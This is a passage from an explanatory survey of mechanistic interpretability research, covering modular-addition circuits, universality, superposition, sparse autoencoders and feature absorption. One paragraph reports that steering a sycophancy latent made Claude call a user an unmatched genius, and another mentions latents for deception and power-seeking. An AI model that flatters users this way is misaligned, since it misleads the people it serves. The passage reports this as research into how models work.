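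The simplest proof of accuracy runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, roughly 17 million. A shorter proof uses the separation into paths described earlier. Gross and colleagues showed that, for this architecture, if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on the sequences that mix them. The proof then only has to check the simpler sequences. Even shorter proofs use details of the explanation, such as the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

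| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% (exact) |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the detailed explanation as well | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third needs 16 times less computation than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker because a proof must assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes its worst possible value. These worst cases multiply in the attention scores, which come from a product of several matrices, each close to a very simple one. When the team simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless.

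Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why small errors don't build up across a network. If so, the method will get harder to use with every added layer. Even with the one-layer networks they studied, they could check every input only for sequences of up to four numbers, and they learned nothing qualitatively new about the networks from the proofs. The proofs were more useful for grading explanations, since more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds for proofs of the same length.

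### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. They called the method above the Clock, and found that a network with fixed, uniform attention used a different one, which they called the Pizza.

The Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but takes the midpoint between them instead of adding their angles. On the twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies at 210°, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 lies at 30°. Both pairs sum to 2, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only needs to work out which line the midpoint is closest to. The two methods give different logits:

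Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. This distance is zero for 4 and 10, which lie opposite each other, so the network can't identify which line the midpoint is on. Using several circles compensates for this. The Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle kept and 91.4% with three. On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

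The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU can supply. When Zhong and colleagues gradually moved from fixed to learned attention, networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, though wider networks needed more attention before they switched. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly met the team's test for circular embeddings. Many of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the study left their algorithms for later work.

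In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. In both, each neuron follows a wave of one frequency, and after a suitable reordering of the numbers the waves look alike. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on its circle, and several frequencies together leave only one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, in which several remainders together identify a number. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

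Their theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose m frequencies are drawn at random and count equally, and n is the modulus. If

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every other by more than δm. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four frequencies are enough, close to the five in the first network. The required number grows only with the logarithm of n, and McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies in trained networks grew in the same way.

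Whether these networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail the term "algorithm" includes. The abstract description explains why they all use a handful of frequencies, but someone trying to predict errors would also need to know why a Pizza network has trouble with opposite numbers and a Clock network doesn't, which the description does not explain.

### Different explanations of the same networks

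Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two. Another is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine elements of several groups and proposed one algorithm for all of them.

It relies on *representations*, which assign each element g a matrix ρ(g) so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. The trace is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the Clock formula. In one network trained on S₅,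 traces from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and ablations supported the account.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the one-dimensional *sign* representation, whose matrices are 1 or −1. Instead, they found neurons that respond to *cosets*, such as the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 5. Each of these neurons adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b. The two numbers cancel exactly when ab belongs to the coset, so combining enough of these neurons identifies ab.

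Much of the evidence fits both accounts because the number of cosets that ab and c share is correlated with the trace. In Stander and colleagues' account, it matters only whether a neuron's total is zero, so ReLU loses information by discarding negative totals. To distinguish the two accounts, they replaced ReLU with the absolute value. The loss fell from about 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻¹², which the matrix account does not predict.

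Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons but missed how the neurons work together. In the circuits they found, the representation's matrices only shuffle a small set of vectors. The *standard* representation of S₅, a four-dimensional one that networks often learn, has five such vectors, and the circuit needs at least 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair. Another representation of the same dimension needs at least 100 neurons, which explains why networks learn it less often.

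Wu and colleagues then turned explanations into proofs, as Gross and colleagues had done, for 100 networks trained on S₅. Proofs based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and took about a third of the time needed to check every input. Those based on the coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues caution that a useless bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the proof itself may be poor. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and got results in the same direction. Passing such interventions is therefore weaker support for an explanation than it seems, though failing them can refute it. The new explanation gave no usable guarantee for roughly half the networks, and many of these departed from it in ways the team could identify.

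Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that the networks varied in which representations they learned and how many. They called this evidence for *weak universality*, in which networks share underlying principles, and against *strong universality*, in which they share the same features and circuits. Some of the variation may come from the task. Networks tended to learn lower-dimensional representations first, but not always. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) derives a similar preference, which is slight when the network combines two elements and grows as it has to combine more.

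### Neurons and features shared by language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested universality in its most literal sense by looking for single neurons that fire on the same text in different models. They compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They counted a neuron as universal if its best matches in the other models correlated with it much more strongly than random mixtures of neurons did. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this standard, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 small.

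Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off was arbitrary, but the neurons that passed it were also unusual in firing rarely and strongly. Most responded to something clear, such as medical text or a comma in the previous token. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) adds that such neurons appear early in training, that over 80% remain universal at later checkpoints, and that removing them significantly raises the loss.

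Two networks can share few neurons and still share many features, because a feature can be a direction that lines up with no single neuron. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares directions between differently seeded models, using a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70m, a small open language model. The directions do not match directly, but they do after a rotation. Some rotation is expected because the residual stream has no preferred axes. The match after rotation suggests that the models represent much the same things in differently oriented spaces. Both the two-layer transformer and Pythia-70m are small, however, and different circuits can still connect matching features.

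Gurnee and colleagues mention that some features of vision models also appear in biological networks, and neuroscientists have reported high-low frequency detectors in the visual cortex of mice. These findings support the idea that different networks learn the same features, but they don't show that the brain computes those features with similar circuits.

The evidence is therefore strongest for shared families of algorithms, though it comes mainly from small networks trained on mathematical tasks, where researchers still disagree about how to describe the family. Shared features have partial support, which is strongest for simple visual features. Shared circuits in the strict sense have the weakest support, since even networks with the same architecture and training data learn different frequencies and representations. A "periodic table" like the one Olah and colleagues hoped for could list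 what a network might contain, but researchers would still have to examine each network to find out which entries it uses.

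## Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature that does not line up with a neuron is hard to find, because a layer has infinitely many directions and nobody knows in advance which ones matter. This was a problem mainly in the later layers of InceptionV1, but almost everywhere in language models. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small model that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model. Only 5,203 accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation.

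Between 2022 and 2024, most researchers stopped treating the neuron as the unit of analysis. They had a theory, superposition, of why neurons were so hard to interpret, and soon a tool, the sparse autoencoder, that seemed to get around the problem.

### Features as directions

The search for better units rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) divides it into two claims. The first is that a network's activations can be broken down into features that make sense independently, and the second is that each feature corresponds to a direction. If two features have directions W₁ and W₂ and are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. Only this representation has to be linear. A network may need many nonlinear layers to detect whether a picture contains a dog and still represent the result along a single direction.

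The best-known evidence that networks represent features as directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. The way networks compute also gives reason to expect this format. A neuron that matches a pattern fires more strongly the better the match, and the next layer can pick out a feature stored along a direction in one step, using only its weights.

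Whether a representation looks linear depends on which features a researcher looks for. Li and colleagues looked for black and white pieces in a network trained on the board game Othello, and at first the network seemed not to store the board along directions. Neel Nanda then found that it did use directions, but for the current player's pieces and the opponent's.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak form, that they describe some concepts. Linear probes and steering support the weak form. The strong form has counterexamples, including the circles in the modular addition networks, where it takes two directions to describe a number's position. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

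It also leaves open what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but then "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude those that a network may have discovered and people have not. They provisionally defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

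### Five features in two dimensions

The superposition hypothesis holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. To find out whether training can produce this, Elhage and colleagues made up the features themselves, so that they knew the right answer. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, the *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m numbers, fewer than n, and tries to restore it:

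h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stores feature i. The model reads the features back by taking the dot product of h with each direction and adding a bias. Training minimises the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Elhage and colleagues gave the model five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

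In the simplest case, an opposite pair, two features share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. If only the first is present, at strength 1, then h = 1 and the dot products are 1 and −1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the model restores both values exactly. If both features are present at strength 1, they cancel, so h = 0 and the model outputs 0 for both.

The pentagon's five features, A to E, point in directions 72° apart. Suppose first that each direction has length 1. When only A is present, at strength 1, the dot product of the hidden vector with each direction is 1 for A, cos 72° = 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and cos 144° = −0.81 for C and D. ReLU sets the negative values to 0 but leaves B and E at 0.31 although neither is present, an error called *interference*.

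A negative bias can remove it. If every direction has length 1.2 and every bias is −0.45, A comes out at 1.45 − 0.45 = 1 and its neighbours at 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. The trained models did learn longer directions and slight negative biases, for this reason. The correction has costs of its own, as the outputs for other inputs show:

| Present in the input | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
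| A at 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B at 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C at 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's output is too low for a weak feature, and too high for two neighbouring features when both are present. When A and C are present together, the model misses both and outputs B, which lies between them. How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. Two or more of the five occur together in 81% of inputs if each is present half the time, but in only 8% if each is present a tenth of the time.

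For inputs with a single feature at full strength, the loss has two parts:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as the model represents more features, and the second grows as their directions interfere. Without ReLU, a negative dot product adds as much to the loss as a positive one of the same size, and a linear model never lowers its loss by storing more features than it has dimensions. ReLU removes the loss from negative interference as long as features appear one at a time, so the model starts by storing features in pairs that point in opposite directions.

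With two features and one dimension, the model can ignore either feature or store both in opposite directions. As Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance, the best solution changed abruptly from one of these options to another. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes three regimes in the same model when all features matter equally: the model may store no more features than it has dimensions, store more but drop some, or store them all.

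Elhage and colleagues also trained models whose features were related. Features that tended to occur together ended up at right angles to each other where possible, while features that never occurred together tended to share a dimension. This fits the guess in *Zoom In* that InceptionV1 could mix cars with dogs because they rarely appear in the same place.

A further experiment tested whether a network can compute with features stored this way. The network had to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons, although the obvious method needs two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the features were sparse, training found approximate solutions in which each neuron helped compute several features. Some models had both single-meaning and polysemantic neurons. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others, so anyone looking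 only at their strongest activations would have thought they had a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues proposed that real networks are, in effect, noisy simulations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron.

The toy model proves that ordinary training can produce superposition, but it does not establish how much superposition a language model has. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but they were much less sure that the pentagons and other neat shapes would.

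### Why wide layers have room

Two-dimensional spaces have little room for features. Once two directions are at right angles, any third lies within 45° of one of them or its opposite. In high-dimensional spaces, nearly all pairs of random directions are close to a right angle. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, because the dot product adds d small positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. In 10,000 dimensions, that is 0.01.

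A layer with many dimensions can hold a very large number of directions that are nearly at right angles. If each direction's entries are chosen at random to be 1/√d or −1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, the chance that a given pair has a cosine larger than ε in absolute value is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). Summing this chance over all pairs shows that about e^(dε²/4) directions can exist with no pair exceeding ε. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this is e^25, or about 70 billion. With d = 1,000 and the same ε, the formula guarantees only 12, far fewer than the 1,000 directions that can be exactly at right angles, so the guarantee is useful only in wide layers or where the network can tolerate more overlap.

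Small overlaps add up when many features are active at once. If 100 unrelated features are active at equal strength in 10,000 dimensions, their combined interference with any other feature is typically √(100/10,000) = 0.1 of that strength. If 10,000 are active, the interference is as large as the signal. A network can therefore store many features in superposition but use only a few at a time.

A network also need not store as many features as it could. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) notes that early attempts to list a model's features found fewer than the square of the layer's dimension, far below a number exponential in that dimension.

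### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one explanation of it. A network can have either without the other, though researchers often treated them as the same idea.

Superposition can occur in representations without neurons, such as the residual stream and word embeddings. These have no preferred axes, so they have no units that could be called polysemantic, but they may still hold more features than dimensions.

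Conversely, a layer with two neurons and two features may store the features at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, although each feature could have had its own neuron. Rotating the axes would separate the features completely, but no rotation can do this in superposition, because there are more features than axes.

A neuron may also follow a quantity that nobody thought to look for. A network can multiply x by y using the identity

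xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

A neuron that responds to x + y fires when either number is large. Someone who varied x and y separately might call it polysemantic, although it tracks a single quantity, the sum.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which training favours a polysemantic neuron, one with mixed meanings, even without superposition. A model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must tell apart four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model is certain of the next token there and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires in the first two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

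This argument redirected the research. Elhage and colleagues had listed three ways to deal with superposition: train models that lack it, find the overlapping directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. Bricken and colleagues first tried training models in which very few neurons could fire at once, in the extreme case only one. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings, so they turned to the second approach.

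The distinction also limits what success with that approach can prove. Barez and colleagues note that a method built to undo superposition can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition, and they still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Recovering thousands of features from a few hundred numbers means solving for more unknowns than there are equations, which is possible only because most of the unknowns are zero. Finding the exact answer is computationally intractable in general, so researchers train a small network called a *sparse autoencoder* to approximate it. They train it on the activations of the model they are studying, whose weights stay fixed.

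1. Run the model on a large body of text and collect its activations at one place, such as an MLP layer or the residual stream. Call one such activation x.
2. The *encoder* computes a number for each *latent*, an entry in the learned dictionary: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ). The vector eᵢ and the constant cᵢ are learned. For most latents the result is 0.
3. The *decoder* adds up the active latents' directions dᵢ in proportion to these numbers: x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.
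4. Compare x̂ with x and adjust the autoencoder's weights to reduce the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first part of the loss is smaller when the copy is more accurate. The second is the sparsity penalty, scaled by λ. Suppose x = (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild x exactly from the first two latents, at strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. It can also use the third alone, at strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ. The loss is therefore lower with the single latent.

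Each direction normally has length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without making anything sparser.

The penalty also makes the active latents too weak. In the example with λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the third latent has a strength of 4.5 instead of 5. Later designs address this. *Gated* autoencoders compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and *JumpReLU* autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent. *Top-k* autoencoders keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty.

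More powerful methods for this kind of problem existed, but Bricken and colleagues worried that they might recover information the model itself could not access. An encoder with one layer of weights and a ReLU is about as capable as the model's own MLP layers.

Training produces a list of unlabeled directions. To label a latent, researchers collect passages on which it fires, both weakly and strongly, and a person or a language model writes a short description. Researchers can test the description by giving it to a language model, which uses it alone to predict how strongly the latent will fire on each token of new text, and comparing the predictions with the real activations. They can also check whether the latent's effect on the output fits the description. The early papers called latents "features", which assumes that the latents match what the network represents.

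### A dictionary for a one-layer model

Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic developed it independently. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and focused on one with 4,096. Of those latents, 168 never fired and 292 fired less than once in a million examples, so the team set them aside.

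One latent responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic script accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, 98% of those on which it fired strongly, and 25% of those on which it fired most weakly. The latent missed some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", where a different latent fired. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way. The neuron that correlated most strongly with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages, which rarely occur together and so can share a neuron with little interference. The dictionary for a second model, trained from different random starting weights, contained a closely matching latent, with a correlation of 0.91.

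The team had picked a convenient example, since Arabic script is easy to check by computer. To assess ordinary latents, co-author Adam Jermyn scored 412 ranges of activation, including weak ones, from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which was which. A score above 8 meant that a range was quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, for which he usually could not form a hypothesis. Claude also labelled latents more successfully than neurons. Given a description, it picked out the tokens that a latent promotes 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

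Latents could describe patterns in the text rather than in the model. The researchers tested this by shuffling the entries in each of the model's weight matrices and training another autoencoder on the shuffled model. The resulting latents mostly responded to single tokens or to nothing recognisable. When the researchers held a latent from the trained model at a high value, the model's text changed to match the latent's label.

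When the autoencoder's output replaced the MLP's activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. These figures don't measure how much of the autoencoder people understand. The experiment made a strong case that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, but only for a model in which every latent acts almost directly on the output.

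### Thirty-four million latents

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. On a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the latents in the smallest autoencoder never fired, compared with 65% in the largest, which left the largest with roughly 12 million latents in use.

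The most famous latent fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Claude 3 Opus scored about a thousand of the latent's activations from 0 to 3 for how well they fitted its description, and the strong ones fitted very well. Some weaker ones occurred on other bridges and tourist sights. The team found it harder to measure whether a latent fires every time its subject comes up. For 82% of the latents sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

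Templeton and colleagues then changed latents while the model ran, a form of *steering*. With the bridge latent fixed at ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Other examples were:

- *Errors in code.* One latent fired on misspelled variables, division by zero and other mistakes in several programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. At three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. At a large negative value, it gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.
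- *Addition.* Another latent fired on functions that add, including functions that add only by calling another function. When the team activated it on code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model gave the answer 3.
- *Flattery.* At five times its maximum, a latent for sycophantic praise led the model to call a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius.

These experiments show that the directions affect the output in the way their labels suggest. But most of them pushed a latent far above its normal range, so they provide little evidence about how the model uses it in ordinary text.

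Removing latents at their normal strength is a better test of that. When asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the model answers Sacramento. The five latents whose removal most reduced its preference for this answer over Albany concerned Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. These look like steps in the reasoning. They would have been hard to find by activation alone, since the Lakers latent was the 70th most active. Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important latents mostly reflected the input or the output.

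They also found latents for deception, power-seeking, insecure code and biological weapons. They warned against concluding much from this, since a model trained on text about lies will represent lying whether or not it lies. They wrote that nothing in the study showed that any latent was useful for safety.

### Superposition as an engineering problem

When the one-layer results appeared in 2023, the main doubt was whether the method would work on a large model. The results on Claude 3 Sonnet seemed to settle that, and many researchers came to see superposition as largely an engineering problem that bigger dictionaries and more computing power would solve. Templeton and colleagues found that the autoencoder's loss fell smoothly and predictably as they used more computation, so they could plan larger runs as developers do for language models.

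Even the gaps seemed to fit this view. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. The team estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. Training one that large would be enormously expensive, but the estimate gave a rough idea of how much work remained.

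The training loss in the same study favored accurate, sparse reconstructions of the activations, but Templeton and colleagues had no independent way to tell whether the latents were the features the model uses. They classed this among the fundamental problems that more computation would not solve. Larger dictionaries added missing features but also split existing ones. A single latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same splitting in their one-layer model, and conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would reach a definite set of true features. If no such set exists, larger dictionaries will keep dividing the same activations more finely, and none will be complete.

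## The open problems listed in January 2025

By the start of 2025, many of the people who had developed sparse autoencoders no longer expected larger dictionaries to be enough. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* explains why. Its 29 authors worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and other companies, universities and nonprofits. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, combined their views into one text for Schmidt Sciences, which funded the work. Individual authors did not have to agree with every part, so the survey is a better guide to what the field considered unsolved than to any one author's views.

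The survey sorts the problems into three groups:

| Group | Problem | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and foundations | Dividing a network into parts | Nobody knows what the right parts are |
| | Describing each part | Inputs that activate a part suggest its role but do not show a cause |
| | Validating the descriptions | Wrong explanations can look convincing |
| Applications | Monitoring | Recognising deception can look like deceiving |
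| | Editing | Pieces of knowledge may share mechanisms |
| | Prediction | Most methods explain one token at a time |
| | Learning science from models | Few scientists have all the necessary skills |
| Society and policy | Using results in regulation | Policies rarely say what role interpretability should play |
| | Agreeing on goals | Researchers judge success in different ways |

### Decomposition, description and validation

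Sharkey and colleagues describe all reverse engineering, whether of an engine, a computer program or a network, as a cycle of decomposition, description and validation. In the work on InceptionV1, researchers treated neurons as the parts, described ten of them as curve detectors, and tested that description partly with the handmade circuit. When a description fails its test, researchers revise it or divide the object differently.

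In concept-based interpretability, researchers instead choose a concept first and then look for the component that represents it, for example by training a probe. They can only find concepts they thought to look for, and networks often rely on others. For example, some image classifiers recognise fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A language model a hundredth the size of GPT-3 predicts the next token better than people do, so it probably does not predict text in the way a person would.

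The survey gives decomposition the most attention because a mistake there spoils the later steps. If a network is divided into the wrong parts, even an accurate description of every part may not explain how the network works. Engineers chose the obvious parts of a transformer, its neurons, attention heads and layers, because they were convenient to build and train. Neurons and heads often do several unrelated jobs. Experiments that edit layers one at a time suggest that whole layers are too coarse, and some representations seem to extend over several layers.

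Older statistical methods, such as principal component analysis, look for patterns across many neurons, but they cannot find more directions than a layer has dimensions, which prevents them from undoing superposition. Sparse dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders, can undo superposition. It had become the most popular way to decompose a network, and the survey criticises it at length.

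### The case against sparse dictionary learning

Dictionaries don't reproduce activations accurately enough. When Gao and colleagues (2024) replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The rise may have been small in absolute terms, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. In GPT-2 small, reconstructions reduced performance by 10% when the autoencoders were trained on task-specific text and by 40% when they were trained on general text.

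Researchers can restore the model's behaviour by adding the missing part back through an *error node*, but this node then contains everything the latents failed to capture. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation predicts much of the error, so the dictionaries seem to miss something systematic. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but a dictionary with one latent for every activation in the data could reproduce each activation perfectly with a single latent without explaining anything.

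The method also takes a lot of compute. A dictionary usually has more parameters than the layer it describes, and a full account of a model would need one for every layer. When the survey appeared, nobody had publicly done this for every part of a model, so it was unclear how much compute it would take in total, or whether that amount would grow faster or more slowly than the size of the models.

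The method also depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which does not hold for every feature. Even where it holds, a list of directions does not show how they are arranged. For the modular addition network, a dictionary might list a frequency's cosine and sine directions without showing that together they form a circle, which the algorithm depends on. Sharkey and colleagues think a list may be adequate if researchers need to know only how a feature relates to a few neighbours, but the problem is fundamental if they need to know how every feature relates to every other.

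Finally, latents describe a network's activations, not the weights and nonlinear functions that compute them. Suppose a latent for Kobe Bryant is active in one layer and a latent for California is active in a later one. The two dictionaries show what the network represents at each layer, but not how it computes the second representation from the first. Finding that out takes further analysis, which can be laborious and may depend on the texts the researcher chooses.

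### How one latent absorbs another

Sparse autoencoders also rest on the assumption that a sparser description is easier to understand. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one way this assumption can fail. They studied how latents represent the first letter of a word, because anyone can check the right answer. Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released for it.

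In one of these autoencoders, the letter L had two latents, one for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and one for tokens that start with a capital "L". This is *feature splitting*, the process that turned one San Francisco latent into eleven in Claude 3 Sonnet. Chanin and colleagues did not think it was necessarily a problem, because both latents are easy to identify and the finer distinction is useful for some purposes.

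*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Latent 6510 in another autoencoder fired on most tokens starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean it fired on all such tokens and no others. But it did not fire on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Latent 1085's direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as that of latent 6510, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of information about the letter.

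The model used this information. Ablating latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than ablating any other latent did. The ablation had no significant effect when the team first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along "starts with S".

The sparsity penalty explains why training produces this arrangement. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have directions at right angles, each of length 1, and that the token "short" contains both at strength 1. The autoencoder has two ways to reproduce it exactly:

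| Arrangement | Latents active on "short" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | "starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | 2λ |
| Absorption | a latent pointing halfway between them, at 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Under absorption, the S latent still activates on "sand" and "silver", so the autoencoder loses no accuracy. Training therefore favours absorption, even though it gives the S latent an exception that nobody would guess from its label.

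Chanin and colleagues checked this with four invented features in a 50-dimensional space. An autoencoder with four latents recovered all the features when they occurred independently. They then made one feature appear only when a second, more common feature was present. The latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer feature appeared. Every feature in this experiment was a sparse, linear direction, so absorption can occur even when the method's main assumptions hold.

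The team found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more frequent in larger or sparser autoencoders. A bigger dictionary may add latents for the London boroughs that a smaller one lacks, but it can also leave more gaps in the latents for general concepts. The measured rates were probably too low, since the test counted only cases where the main latent did not activate and a single other latent clearly dominated.

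First letters are an unusual concept, and the experiments do not show how often a latent for, say, deception would have similar gaps. However, absorption happens because a general feature is always present when a more specific one is, and that condition must be common. If a general deception latent failed to activate, a latent for one particular kind of deception might have absorbed it.

The sparsity penalty can also merge features that a person would keep apart. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first and broke a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Sharkey and colleagues suggest rewarding short overall descriptions instead of sparsity, but add that perhaps no such proxy for interpretability is good enough. Later designs have tried to reduce these problems. One of these, *Tree SAE* (2026), learns a hierarchy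 of latents and still uses the first-letter test to measure absorption and splitting.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

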